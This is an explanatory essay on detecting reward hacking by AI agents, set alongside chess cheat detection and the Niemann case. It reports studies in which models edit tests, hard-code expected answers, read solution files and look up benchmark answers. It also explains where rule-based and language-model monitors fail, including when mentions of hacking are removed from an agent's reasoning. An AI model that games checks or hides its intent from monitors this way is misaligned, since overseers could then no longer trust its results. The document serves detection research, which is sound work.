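A held-out check is a hidden retest, as described earlier. An agent that passes the visible tests but fails the held-out ones may have written code for the visible tests alone. The examiner doesn't need to estimate the agent's ability, but does need to know how often honest work fails in the same way. If 5% of honest repairs that pass the visible tests fail the hidden ones, then 100 such repairs should produce about 5 failures, with a standard deviation of about 2, so 18 failures would need another explanation.

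Removing the agent's access to the answers can also show a gap. NIST cites a Scale AI finding that models used search tools to look up benchmark answers, and that their performance fell by about 15% when Scale blocked a website hosting many of the benchmarks. Some of that fall could come from losing legitimate information. Zhong and colleagues saw this problem when they hid the test files from coding agents. Successful cheating fell almost to zero, but the agents also did worse on the ordinary, solvable tasks. Making the files read-only instead restored honest performance and stopped agents from editing the tests, though they could still write code that recognised the tested inputs.

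Human ratings can serve as the held-out check when the grader is a language model. Akter, Shihab and Sharma (2026), in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, trained models to write summaries that a GPT-4 grader would score highly. They compared the grader's scores with human ratings at ten checkpoints saved during training. The correlation fell from 0.84 at the first checkpoint to 0.61 at the tenth. With a Llama-3-70B grader, it fell from 0.79 to 0.58.

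The correlation can fall without reward hacking. If all the summaries become good, their quality varies less, which can lower the correlation even if the grader is as accurate as before. Here, however, the human raters also came to prefer the trained model's output less often, so hacking is the better explanation. This method requires a continuing supply of human ratings.

### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

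The uncertainty about honest performance disappears if the only way to pass a task is to cheat. Some benchmarks contain such tasks by accident, because their answer keys are wrong. In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) searched for questions on which stronger models were less likely to agree with the key. In results from 114 models on seven benchmarks, 95% of the 200 most suspicious questions had a wrong key.

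Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B, a reward model (a model trained to score other models' answers), agreed with the wrong answer keys 78% of the time, against 38% for comparable reward models. Land and Bikel think that it may have seen the benchmark data in training, or that its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. They cannot tell which from the answers alone. Agreement with wrong keys is still better evidence of these problems than a high score is, because greater ability would not explain it.

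Zhong and colleagues deliberately made the tests in ImpossibleBench wrong. They had Claude Sonnet 4 either change one expected result or add a test that contradicted an existing one. For the tasks from SWE-bench, they then ran each altered test on the original correct repair and on the unrepaired program, both of which should fail. They discarded the altered tests that either program passed, which were 8.8% of those with one changed result and 3.4% of those with an added contradiction. They skipped this check for the short programming puzzles, which had no standard solutions, so a few faulty tasks could account for part of GPT-5's 2.9% cheating rate on puzzles with one changed result.

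They tested eight models, allowing up to ten submissions per task. The cheating rates depended heavily on the setup:

- On puzzles with contradictory tests, GPT-5's rate ranged from 92% to 1% depending on the prompt. The strictest prompt told the agent to stop and report flawed tests.
- On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, a looser prompt raised GPT-5's rate from 54% to 66%, and Claude Opus 4.1's from 50% to 55%.
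- An option to end the attempt by flagging the task for a human cut GPT-5's rate on those tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It had much less effect on Opus 4.1.

A pass on a valid impossible task is close to proof that the agent cheated on that task. It is much weaker evidence that the agent cheated on the ordinary tasks it passed, where it could have succeeded honestly. An examiner can mix impossible tasks into a training run as a check, but rewarding a pass on one of them would teach the agent to cheat.

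### Games with planted loopholes

Agents can also cheat on tasks they could have solved. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) added a simulated file system to 21 text games, including Wordle, sudoku and Battleship, and planted loopholes in it. In single-player games, the agent could open a file containing the solution or exploit a bug in the game's code. For example, the altered Wordle accepts a one-letter guess and fills in the rest from the secret word. In two-player games, the agent could read its opponent's private instructions or insert text into what the opponent saw. The software records each use of a loophole, so nobody has to interpret the rollout to decide whether the agent cheated.

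Twelve models each did five rollouts of every game. In each rollout, a model played the game three times and kept its memory from one play to the next. The table gives the share of rollouts in which a model used the loophole at least once.

| Model | Read the solution | Exploited the bug | Read opponent's instructions | Inserted text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 28% | 2.9% | 2.9% |
| o3 | 29.1% | 35% | 0% | 0% |
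| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.2% | 8% | 34.3% | 31.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 56.3% | 32% | 25.7% | 0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 10% | 28% | 60% | 5.7% |
| Average of all 12 | 12.7% | 34.8% | 17.5% | 3.8% |

A low rate for one loophole does not predict a low rate for another. The bug column has only about 25 rollouts per model, so the smaller differences could easily be chance. For example, GPT-5.4's 28% is 7 of 25 rollouts, and GPT-5-codex's 40% is 10 of 25.

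In separate experiments with five of the models, Roth and colleagues made three games harder in steps, for instance by cutting Wordle guesses from six to two. Most of these models hacked more as the games got harder. This supports looking for surprising passes on hard tasks, where agents have the most reason to cheat. An explicit ban reduced hacking but did not eliminate it. In a ten-game version of Wordle, models that had hacked once almost always hacked again.

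The benchmark also reports how often each model wins the games in which it did not hack. This win rate will overestimate the model's honest ability if models hack mainly when a game is going badly, because the remaining games will be the easier ones.

Some recorded hacks may be innocent. The prompt told agents they had access to the files and did not forbid reading them, so an agent might open the solution out of curiosity. A weak agent might trigger a bug by accident. Roth and colleagues think most of the hacks were deliberate, because the models repeated them and sometimes, in their reasoning, described them as cheating.

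### How early the reasoning earns the reward

Tests with planted loopholes measure a model's tendency to hack, but an examiner may need to know whether one answer came from an unknown loophole. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, assume that exploiting a loophole usually takes less work than doing the task. Many language models write out their reasoning before answering, but the length of that reasoning does not show how much of it was necessary, because a model that has found the answer in its instructions can still write a long and plausible derivation.

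The TRACE method cuts off a model's written reasoning at several points and forces the model to answer immediately. For mathematics problems, it samples five answers at each point and records the share that earn the reward. It then plots this share against the percentage of the reasoning kept and measures the area under the curve. If the model earns the reward only after the last tenth of its reasoning, the area is about 0.1. If it earns the reward 90% of the time from the first tenth onwards, the area is about 0.8. TRACE flags an answer if its area is above the model's average from before reinforcement learning, when the model presumably did not hack.

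Wang and colleagues tested this on small open models, mostly from the Qwen2.5 family, which they trained on tasks with deliberate loopholes. In mathematics, either the problem's ID number gave away the answer or the grader accepted any negative number. In programming, either the prompt contained a solution or the grader accepted any program that used the keyword "else". To label the hacks in the first mathematics setting, they replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one and checked whether the model failed.

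F1 combines precision and recall into one number between 0 and 1. On a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model given a leaked answer, TRACE reached an F1 of nearly 1.0 in mathematics and about 0.6 in programming. A larger language model that read the same reasoning for signs of cheating scored about 0.7 in mathematics and below 0.1 in programming. When only part of the training data had a loophole, TRACE still exceeded 0.8 in mathematics. Sorting answers by their TRACE scores also helped another language model discover that the identification numbers leaked the answers.

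TRACE fails in several situations:

- A model may write no reasoning at all. The smallest Qwen model learned to do this in one of the programming settings.
- A model may know the answer early for honest reasons, because the problem is easy or because it can guess from a short list of options.
- Reinforcement learning may teach a model to keep reasoning after it has solved a problem, which raises its scores in general.
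- If the model already hacked before the training, the threshold is too high.

An early answer is suspicious only if the problem should take work, just as a quick, strong chess move may be an obvious one. TRACE would be harder to apply to an agent that runs commands than to a model solving a mathematics problem, because the examiner would have to restore the files and programs to their state at each point where the reasoning is cut off.

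### Changing the output to test the grader

The Evaluator Stress Test by Akter and colleagues examines what the grader is rewarding. It applies mainly to written answers scored by a language model. The examiner makes five versions of an answer with a different layout, for instance by turning paragraphs into bullet points, and five that paraphrase or condense the text but keep the layout. Automatic checks reject versions that change the meaning too much. If F is the average loss of score from the layout changes and C the average loss from the content changes, the test computes

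G = F / (F + C + ε)

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A value of G above 0.6 counts as reward hacking.

In one of the paper's examples, a repetitive answer full of bullet points and headings got 8.2 out of 10 from the grader and 5.1 from human raters. Its F was 0.31 and its C was −0.12, which gives G ≈ 1.6. For a good answer, F was 0.08 and C was 0.15, so G was about 0.35. The paper says that G always lies between 0 and 1, but G is above 1 in the first example. If C had been −0.4, G would have been negative and the test would have missed the hack. The ratio is also unstable for honest answers, because a faithful paraphrase should barely change the score, so C is close to zero.

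The main experiment covered four writing tasks, two sizes of Llama-3 model and two graders, with human labels for 1,200 pairs of answers. Akter and colleagues report 74.2% precision and 78.6% recall overall, but these figures are for the best of their eight combinations of task and grader. The averages are about 72% and 76%. The reported figures also depend on three detectors used together. Removing the stress test lowers F1 from 0.734 to 0.694, so its own contribution is modest.

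The test does badly on hacks that don't depend on layout. It caught 14% of confident falsehoods, 12% of answers that flattered the user's opinion and 18% of invented citations. The detector that tracks agreement between the grader and people caught 67–71% of these.

The evidence for the stress test comes only from the writing tasks. Akter and colleagues also report that it reached 78.4% precision and 81.7% recall on simpler agents, such as those that play Atari games. But *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) had already reported the same two figures for a set of six anomaly detectors, none of which changes the agent's output or environment.

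The natural equivalent for a coding agent would be to change the test inputs and their expected results together. A correct program would still pass, but one with the old answers hard-coded would fail.

### What reruns can replace

The comparisons with chess that follow are inferences from how the methods work. The biggest advantage of investigating an agent is that the examiner can run it again. A chess player suspected of using a phone cannot replay the tournament without it, and would remember the games. An agent can attempt the same task 40 times with a loophole open and 40 times with it closed, with no memory of earlier attempts. If it passes 16 times with the loophole and 4 times without, the difference has a z-score of about 3.1. The calculation requires no skill rating, estimate of task difficulty or data from other agents. An examiner can learn more by altering the task, as Wang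 and colleagues did when they planted a wrong answer and checked whether the model copied it.

This works only if closing the loophole leaves the honest task equally hard. Hiding the tests, as Zhong and colleagues did, made the honest task harder, because honest agents also use tests to find their mistakes. Forty reruns of one task also give little evidence about the agent's behaviour on other tasks.

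Changing ability is a bigger problem for agents than for chess players. Even a fast-improving child changes slowly compared with a model in training, whose developers want it to improve from one checkpoint to the next. An examiner who relies on an old estimate of ability will mistake honest progress for hacking. But if the examiner updates the estimate using tasks with loopholes, hacking will raise the estimate and be counted as ability. The remedy is to measure each checkpoint again on tasks without known loopholes. This need not take many questions. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues could reproduce the full scores on several safety benchmarks with about ten well-chosen questions each, though long agent tasks would cost much more per item.

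Regan can fit his model to a decade of in-person games, in which most players were presumably honest. There may be no such population of honest agents, since all twelve models in Roth and colleagues' benchmark exploited at least some of the planted bugs. By closing every known loophole, an examiner can still collect honest rollouts from agents that would cheat elsewhere. But any undiscovered loophole stays open in the baseline too, so the comparison will underestimate how much the agent hacks.

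## How chess sites combine move statistics with other signals

Besides a player's moves, chess websites record how long each move took and whether the player left the browser window. In some events they also watch the player through a camera. Chess.com, the largest of these sites, keeps the details of its detection system secret, but it has published enough for an outsider to follow most of the steps in a case.

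### From suspicion to a closed account

An opponent's report can start a case. According to the *Fair Play Update* (2026) for March, a report almost always triggers an automatic review of the reported player's games, and reports lead to thousands of closures a month. But Chess.com's own checks, which cover about 20 million games a day, find most of the cheaters. New accounts get extra attention. TarjeiJS explains in *100,000 Accounts Closed Per Month As Chess.com Eyes New Anti-Cheating Measures* that the system regularly produces "checkpoint" reports on these accounts' rating gains, strength of play and more than 100 other gameplay factors. In mid-2025, nearly 40% of closed accounts were at most two weeks old, and the median account had played 52 games before closure.

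If a combination of factors makes a performance extremely improbable, Chess.com's system closes the account without human review. Analysts review the less clear cases. In *Cheating And Fair Play On Chess.com*, the site reported that about 85% of closures were automatic, and in November 2025 it put the figure at 90%.

Chess.com listed some of its signals in the *Hans Niemann Report* (2022). Its analysts remove the opening and some endgame moves, then compare the player's remaining moves with an engine's, giving special attention to critical moments. They compare the player with similar players and with the player's own past. They also check browser behaviour and whether the player spent more time on harder moves.

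The Strength Score, one of the move statistics, measures how closely a player's moves resemble an engine's on a scale from 0 to 150. The best humans reach about 100 over several games, while an engine alone scores 125 to 150. The score alone does not separate cheats from honest players. Two dozen grandmasters who confessed to cheating had scores from 70 to 103. One of them, a player in the world's top 100, had a score that was not enough to act on, and the analysts built their case by reviewing his ten games move by move. He then admitted using help in five of them. Chess.com had offered him a new account in return for an honest admission, so his confession supports the method less strongly than a spontaneous one would.

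Players with titles such as grandmaster get a stricter review, because they can play extremely well without help. *Titled Review Process Explained* (Korley, 2025) describes a committee of eight analysts who meet weekly to discuss the three or four most prominent cases, for 30 to 60 minutes each. Some members are assigned to make the best argument for or against closing the account. The committee then votes "conclusive cheating", "inconclusive" or "no concern", and a single dissent keeps the account open. This rule should prevent some false accusations, but it offers less protection than eight independent tests would, because all eight analysts see much the same evidence.

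### Watching the player

Since September 2025, Chess.com has required everyone in its prize events to use Proctor, a program that shows staff the player's desktop and running applications and sends them sound and video from two cameras. By December, Chess.com had closed six accounts for violations it saw through Proctor, mostly impersonation or help from another person. Korley (2025) reports in *Proctor Eliminates Most Cheating in Prize Events* that Chess.com settled all six cases from the video, without any statistics.

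Closures of titled players' accounts for cheating in prize events also fell by half, and seven of the closures that still occurred came from events without Proctor. Closures for cheating in ordinary games rose. Korley attributes the rise to analysts having more time for those games, but it could also have happened because some cheaters moved there from prize events.

### What the closure figures measure

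Chess.com closed 130,000 accounts in March 2026, including 18 belonging to titled players. In January it closed 152,000, or 0.52% of active users, up from 0.48% in December, according to that month's *Fair Play Update* (2026).

These figures measure enforcement, not the true rate of cheating. A new rule can raise the number of closures even if cheating does not increase. *Fair Play Update* (Rozovsky, 2025) mentions automatic bans, introduced that October, that stopped one group of cheats much faster. Analysts also search old games, so a closure this month may be for cheating last year. The totals include people who lose on purpose to get weaker opponents, but leave out cheats whom the system misses. One person can also open several accounts. In 2022 Chess.com estimated that fewer than 0.14% of its players ever cheat, which is hard to compare with the closure of 0.52% of active users' accounts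 in one month.

Chess.com has also tried to estimate cheating without counting account closures. It compared the number of unusually good performances in Titled Tuesday, its weekly prize event for titled players, with the number that natural variation would produce. In an invented example, if natural variation would put 2% of performances above some threshold and 3% are above it, the extra percentage point is a rough estimate of cheating.

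*Fair Play Team Estimates Cheating Rate In Titled Tuesday* also reports that Chess.com eventually closed the accounts of 3.6% of the 674 players in the study who had overperformed at least once, and 0.7% of the 3,666 who never had. That is about 24 accounts in the first group and 26 in the second, so the overperformance test alone would not have flagged roughly half of the players whose accounts were closed.

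### Lichess's open tools

The chess site Lichess publishes the code of two cheat-detection programs, Irwin and Kaladin. According to a forum user in *How Do Lichess Detect Cheater?*, Irwin looks for play typical of engines, and Kaladin looks for play unusual for the player. Irwin first analyses the games with the Stockfish engine and then assesses them with a neural network, according to the code repository *irwin*. Kaladin works from summary statistics about the player. Both programs take data such as moves and move times and return a score between 0 and 1 for how likely the player is to be a cheat. Lichess's moderators use these scores in their decisions.

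The accuracy of either program is hard to judge. Outsiders can compare the scores with Lichess's bans, but a banned player with a low score may be a cheat whom the program missed and moderators caught using other signals. A ban also does not prove that the player cheated. The accuracy of only 52–57% mentioned earlier was for separate neural networks, research models that used Lichess games.

### Adding z-scores

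When two signals are independent, they can make a strong case together even if neither does alone. An honest player's z-score has a variance of 1, so the sum of two independent z-scores has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2. Dividing by √2 puts the sum back on the usual scale:

z = (z_1 + z_2) / √2

Regan gives the example of a player with a z-score of 3.5 for the quality of his moves and another 3.5 for his behaviour in the website's interface. The combined score is 7/√2, or about 4.95. An honest player reaches 3.5 on one signal about one time in 4,300, and a combined 4.95 about one time in 2.7 million.

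Multiplying 4,300 by itself gives about 18 million, which is the rarity of reaching 3.5 on both signals. The combined test gives a different figure because it also counts other ways of reaching the same total, such as 4.5 and 2.5.

If the signals have correlation ρ among honest players, the variance of their sum is 2 + 2ρ. With a correlation of 0.5, the combined score is only 7/√3, or about 4.04. An honest player scores that high about once in 37,000 times, roughly 70 times as often as if the signals were independent.

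Such correlations are likely in chess. A child who has improved faster than her rating will play better than expected and probably also faster, so her outdated rating raises both scores. Easy positions also lead to quick, accurate moves. Regan notes that independence has to be judged relative to a player's known tendencies. For example, someone who always switches windows to change the music should not get a high interface score for doing it again.

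Correlation matters even more with 100 signals. Suppose each gives an unremarkable z-score of 1. If the signals are independent, their combined z-score is 100/√100 = 10, which is overwhelming evidence. A correlation of just 0.1 between every pair lowers it to about 3.0, and adding more signals of the same kind could never raise it above 3.2. The number of factors in Chess.com's system is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy, and Chess.com has not published how it combines them.

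Signals can also have different weights:

z = (w_1 z_1 + w_2 z_2) / √(w_1² + w_2²)

Suppose a cheat reads moves from a phone and never leaves the browser window, so he scores 5 on moves and 0 on interface behaviour. With equal weights, his combined score is about 3.5, below FIDE's online threshold of 4.25. Doubling the weight of the moves raises it to about 4.5. But choosing the weights after seeing the scores could make many honest players look guilty, so analysts must set the weights in advance.

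Some evidence, such as a player's clothing, has no z-score of its own. Regan mentions a player who wore a heavy sweater in hot June weather and had a z-score of 3.29, about a one-in-2,000 result. If ten honest players a year dress like that, one of them will score that high about once in 200 years. An arbiter who kept a list of ten such oddities would see a coincidence of this kind about every 20 years. Green sneakers are also unusual but have nothing to do with cheating, and Regan says that judging a player by them would be selection bias. After he improved his model and received more games, the z-score of the player in the sweater rose above 6.

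### The Niemann case

On 4 September 2022 Hans Niemann, a 19-year-old American grandmaster, beat the world champion Magnus Carlsen at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament and later accused Niemann of cheating more, and more recently, than he had admitted. Niemann said he had cheated online at 12 and again in "random games" at 16. He denied ever cheating over the board or while streaming, and said he had not cheated in a tournament with prize money since he was 12.

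In October, Chess.com's *Hans Niemann Report* concluded that Niemann had probably cheated in more than 100 online games between July 2015 and August 2020, including games in several prize events and 25 games that he streamed. Chess.com cited the quality of his moves, its analysts' review and his window switching. In a letter to Niemann, it claimed that he played much better when he switched to another screen during his moves, but the letter gave no figures.

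Comparing the moves Niemann made with and without switching away from the game measures his play against his own, which adding an interface score to a move score does not do. An outdated rating would therefore not create a difference between the two sets of moves. The comparison could still mislead if he tended to switch away in easy positions.

Regan agreed that Niemann had cheated online but put the number of games at 32 to 55, as TarjeiJS reports in *Carlsen Not Guilty On 3/4 Counts In Niemann Ruling*. Chess.com marked every game as probable cheating in ten of the eleven events and matches on its list, which may explain part of the gap between the two counts.

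For FIDE, Regan analysed the Sinquefield Cup and 13 of Niemann's over-the-board tournaments from the preceding three years, and found no statistical evidence of cheating. In the game against Carlsen, Niemann matched the engine on 71% of moves, about 10 percentage points more than a player of Carlsen's class usually does. But the positions were easy, and Regan's model predicted 69%, he told the student newspaper The Spectrum (*From ‘toilet-gate’ to anal beads*).

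In September 2022, before Chess.com published its findings, Regan also said he saw nothing suspicious in Niemann's online games from the previous two years (ChessBase, 2022). The games on Chess.com's list were older, and Chess.com knew of no evidence that Niemann had cheated online after August 2020. When Niemann later sued Chess.com and Carlsen, Regan told Time magazine that the lawsuit had stretched his statements too far and that he largely endorsed Chess.com's report.

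Chess.com also ran its own statistics on the over-the-board games, though it had built its system for faster online games and had no record of the time Niemann spent on each move. His Strength Score ranked sixth among 13 comparable players, and he had fewer near-perfect games than most of them. Chess.com advised against drawing any conclusion from his score at the Sinquefield Cup, which dropped from 97 to 86 after the organisers began delaying the broadcast by 15 minutes. The drop might look suspicious, but another player's score rose by almost 13 points at the same time.

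The website Pawnalyze used a third measure, the points Niemann scored, and found that his rating had risen faster than anyone else's at his level. Regan's test of move quality showed nothing unusual over the same period. Both results can be right, because a player also scores more points when his opponents play badly. Amateur analysts had singled out the Capablanca Memorial, a tournament Niemann won. Regan found that Niemann played about as well as expected there, while his opponents underperformed.

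FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case* reports that its investigators found no evidence that Niemann had cheated over the board. But ChessBase's *FIDE Ethics Commission fines Carlsen 10,000 euros* reports that the commission accepted Carlsen's point that statistics are very unlikely to expose a top grandmaster who cheats on a single move. Niemann's lawsuit was settled in August 2023.

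### Secrecy

Chess.com keeps its detection methods secret because a cheater who knew which signals trigger an automatic ban, and at what level, could stay just below that level.

The drawback is that outsiders cannot check the system. Chess.com points to a 2016 review by the Harvard statistician Natesh Pillai, who confirmed that the algorithms worked as intended, and to a 2020 endorsement by the US Chess Federation. It has also shown the system to dozens of strong players, who praised it after signing non-disclosure agreements. None of this gives the public an error rate, and Chess.com has added new rules since the endorsement. Chess.com also cites its low rate of successful appeals, but its own team decides those appeals.

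Even the published evidence can be hard to check. Chess.com's letter to Niemann dates his match with Daniel Naroditsky to 28 July 2020, while the table in its report lists games between them on 11 April. The dates for another opponent, David Paravyan, differ by more than a month. These may be separate matches or mistakes, and readers cannot tell which without the underlying data.

Outsiders can partly check Chess.com's cheat detection. Regan used his own model to reproduce the findings of Chess.com's published analysis of upsets in Titled Tuesday, as he explains in *Evidence against widespread cheating in Titled Tuesday competitions*. His result supports Chess.com's claim that cheating in the event was not widespread, but it does not test the decision to close any particular account. Chess.com could probably also let an outside statistician run its system on games from supervised tournaments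 and publish the share of players it flags, since cheats would learn little from that number.

### What an AI laboratory can record

The comparison with AI laboratories is an inference from how these systems work. A laboratory usually controls the computer its agent runs on, so it can record every command, file opened and network request. These logs can show that the agent opened the answer file and what the file contained, whereas window switching shows only that a chess player looked at something else. If the record is clear enough, the statistics are unnecessary, as with the six closures under Proctor.

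The laboratory can also rerun part of a task with a loophole open and closed. If it has saved the agent's files and conversation from just before a suspicious action, it can restart the agent from that point many times, with and without the answer file, and compare the success rates. Replaying is harder when the agent has changed a live website or sent an email, because the laboratory cannot restore the outside world.

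A laboratory that combines signals still has to account for the model's habits. All rollouts from one checkpoint share these habits, so a model that lists the test folder at the start of every task will do so even when it is working honestly. The laboratory can measure such habits, and estimate how strongly the signals are correlated in honest work, by running the same checkpoint on tasks without known loopholes. Chess.com can estimate that correlation only from players it assumes are honest.

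## Monitors that read an agent's actions and reasoning

One evaluation may produce thousands of rollouts, so researchers rely on monitors to check them. A monitor is a procedure that reads rollouts, or statistics about them, and flags suspected reward hacking. The simplest monitors apply fixed rules to files and commands. Others use a language model to judge the transcript, with or without the agent's written reasoning, or apply a classifier trained on examples.

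### Fixed rules

A fixed rule takes the agent's files or commands and returns yes, no or a count. An obvious rule for coding tasks is to flag every rollout in which the agent changed the test file. Such a rule takes almost no compute, and anyone can see why it flagged a rollout.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared rules with more expensive monitors. They had Qwen3-8B, a small open language model, solve programming-contest problems in up to three turns. The model could edit the visible tests in only one of the task's two versions. They used twelve hidden test cases per problem to check whether a solution worked. To collect enough examples of cheating, they told the model to make the visible tests pass "by any means necessary".

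Flagging every edit to the tests gave a ROC AUC of 0.92 when the model could edit them, but 0.5, no better than guessing, when they were read-only. The rule failed there because the model cheated by writing the expected answers into its solution instead. Jiang and colleagues also fitted weights to 22 features of the files, including how many of the expected outputs appeared word for word in the solution. The weighted features reached an AUC of 0.985 over both versions and took about a millisecond per rollout to check. But they could choose good features because they knew which hacks to expect.

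Rules that search for particular words miss other ways of saying the same thing. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (Dubois, Zorer and colleagues, 2026), a guide by the UK AI Security Institute, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and other evaluators, gives an example from cybersecurity transcripts. A search for "dangerous", "not able" or "sorry" found a few refusals, but other transcripts contained clear refusals without any of these words. The guide also recommends reading successful rollouts with suspiciously few steps. Its suggestion to read rollouts of models that solve hard tasks while failing easier ones is an informal version of a person-fit test.

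Some reward hacks involve no single command that a rule could flag. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In one task, two language-model judges agreed on 41 cases of reward hacking, none of which was directly visible in the code. The judges had to infer the hacking from the course of each run, and the evidence they cited typically covered about half of the run's steps.

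### Language models as reviewers

A language model can judge a transcript without a separate rule for every hack. It receives instructions and the transcript, and returns a score, usually with an explanation. Longer transcripts take more computation to review. In Jiang and colleagues' short tasks, a review by Qwen3-8B took 1,140 extra tokens (word fragments) and 36 milliseconds, but a long agent rollout can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

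CAISI, which is part of NIST, used this method to search its old evaluation logs (*Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*, 2025). CAISI gave three language models each transcript, its original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples of what to include and exclude. The models could also report kinds of cheating that weren't on the list. Each model rated its confidence in its findings from 1 to 10, and CAISI counted a detection if the average was at least 5. People then checked every case in which cheating seemed to have produced a successful solution.

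Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, give these results as lower bounds:

| Benchmark | How the agent cheated | Share of logs |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (hacking puzzles) | Found answers or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up a newer version of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks or wrote code just for the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench, internal version | Crashed the server without using the intended flaw | 4.8% |

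The CVE-Bench figure comes from only 15 tasks, and several models found the same loopholes in a few of them. CAISI attributes all five cases of disabled checks or test-specific code on SWE-bench Verified to one model, o4-mini. Failed attempts were much more common. All 14 models examined on Cybench tried at least once to guess the secret answer from clues in the prompt, and none succeeded. Several models also edited the tests on SWE-bench, but this didn't help them because the benchmark restores the tests before grading.

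CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* recommends starting with reviewers that flag too much, because people can discard false alarms but won't see the cases a reviewer misses. Telling the reviewers the intended solution made them much more reliable, especially on hacking puzzles, where an honest solution can look like cheating. CAISI also found unclear rules by looking at cases on which the three models disagreed.

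An evaluator needs transcripts with known labels to measure how many hacks the reviewers missed, because human checks of flagged cases do not show this. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, was using monitors without such labels, so it created *MALT* (2025), a collection of manually reviewed agent transcripts.

### RH-Detect and its six detectors

*RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combines MALT with ten other public datasets, which all used different labels and formats. Each of the 92,761 rows contains a task prompt, one or more responses and a label for whether each response is a hack. Other fields record who or what checked the label and whether someone had told the model to hack. The benchmark sorts hacks into six categories, such as padding an answer to please the grader, hard-coding test results and rewriting the reward code. Where a hack had no honest counterpart,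 Quan and colleagues added one from the same task or source if they could.

About 72% of the rows are multiple-choice questions. The main experiment used 5,021 free-form responses from six of the datasets and left out transcripts longer than 32,000 tokens. With no special training, six language models received the same instructions and returned a probability of reward hacking from 0 to 100. A score of 50 or more counted as a flag.

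| Detector | ROC AUC | False positive rate | Accuracy on MALT and TRACE | Accuracy on other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Flash | 0.962 | 3.5% | 80.2% | 96.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0.960 | 2.2% | 82.5% | 95.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0.960 | 9.4% | – | – |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.936 | 6.4% | 81.2% | 91.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.890 | 6.2% | 76.2% | 88.3% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 0.817 | 35.3% | 83.0% | 73.6% |

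Grok's results exclude MALT because the provider withdrew the model before that test. GPT-5 Nano gave high scores to many honest responses, so a higher threshold would reduce its false positives. However, its ROC AUC was also the lowest.

MALT and TRACE contain long transcripts of agents using tools. (This TRACE is the dataset introduced in *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), not Wang and colleagues' method of the same name.) On these two sources, the four stronger detectors with complete results lost 11 to 16 percentage points of accuracy, and their recall, the share of hacks they caught, fell by 25 to 28 points. These transcripts most resemble those an AI laboratory would want to monitor, so the overall scores probably overstate how well the detectors would work for that purpose.

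Quan and colleagues caution that the sources differ in many ways, including length, type of hack and how the hacks arose. Where the labels came from could also matter. People checked the labels in MALT and TRACE, which supply 936 of the 5,021 responses. The labels in the other four sources came from a language model or a fixed rule, or were not checked. A detector may agree with some of those labels partly because language models tend to make similar judgments.

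### Adding the agent's written reasoning

Many agents write out their reasoning before they act, and sometimes they write that they intend to cheat. In March 2025 Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* that a monitor built on GPT-4o caught 95% of the main hacks in a training run when it had both the reasoning and the actions, compared with 60% when it had only the actions.

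In *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison on newer models. They collected 331 command-line tasks whose checks an agent can bypass, and told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to look for bypasses. GPT-5.4 then scored 3,632 successful hacks and 2,352 honest rollouts for suspiciousness.

| Version of the hacking transcript | ROC AUC | Hacks caught at a 5% false positive rate |
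|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.97 | 82% |
| Reasoning rewritten to omit mentions of hacking | 0.95 | 62% |
| Actions and their results only | 0.92 | 44% |

ROC AUC falls only slightly, while the share of hacks caught falls by nearly half. ROC AUC averages over all thresholds, including lenient ones that no evaluator would use, so a large drop in detection at a strict threshold can have little effect on it.

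The experiment has two weaknesses. First, the agents were told to hack, so they had little reason to disguise their intentions. Transcripts from agents that hack on their own initiative may contain less evidence of their intentions. Second, the honest transcripts kept their reasoning in all three comparisons, so the results do not show how well the monitor would work if it had only the actions from every rollout.

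Reading an agent's reasoning helps some monitors but not others. In RH-Detect, removing the reasoning lowered Qwen 3.5 Flash's ROC AUC from 0.977 to 0.950 on a set of 800 responses, but made no difference to GPT-5 Nano's. On a larger set, removing it raised the score of the much smaller Qwen3.5-4B from 0.779 to 0.849, perhaps because the reasoning had distracted the model. All three monitors did poorly when given only the reasoning without the actions, scoring between 0.59 and 0.66.

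Quan and colleagues also had a model pick out suspicious excerpts for a monitor to judge. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 0.958 with excerpts it chose itself, nearly as high as with the full transcript, but 0.879 with excerpts chosen by GPT-5 Nano. A laboratory that uses a cheap model to shorten its transcripts may therefore lose evidence before a better model reads them.

Written reasoning can also leave out what actually determined the answer, and penalising flagged reasoning can teach a model to conceal its intentions.

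### Classifiers trained on examples

Training a detector on labelled transcripts can let it run with little compute. Quan and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to answer with a single word, yes or no, and used the probability of "yes" as the score. They left one source at a time out of the training data and tested on it. Average ROC AUC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but changes for individual sources ranged from a gain of 0.239 to a loss of 0.140.

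When trained on the multiple-choice questions, the detector scored a nearly perfect 0.999 on new questions of that kind but only 0.492 on free-form responses. It had apparently learned something specific to the format. A test on held-back rows from the same dataset would not have revealed this.

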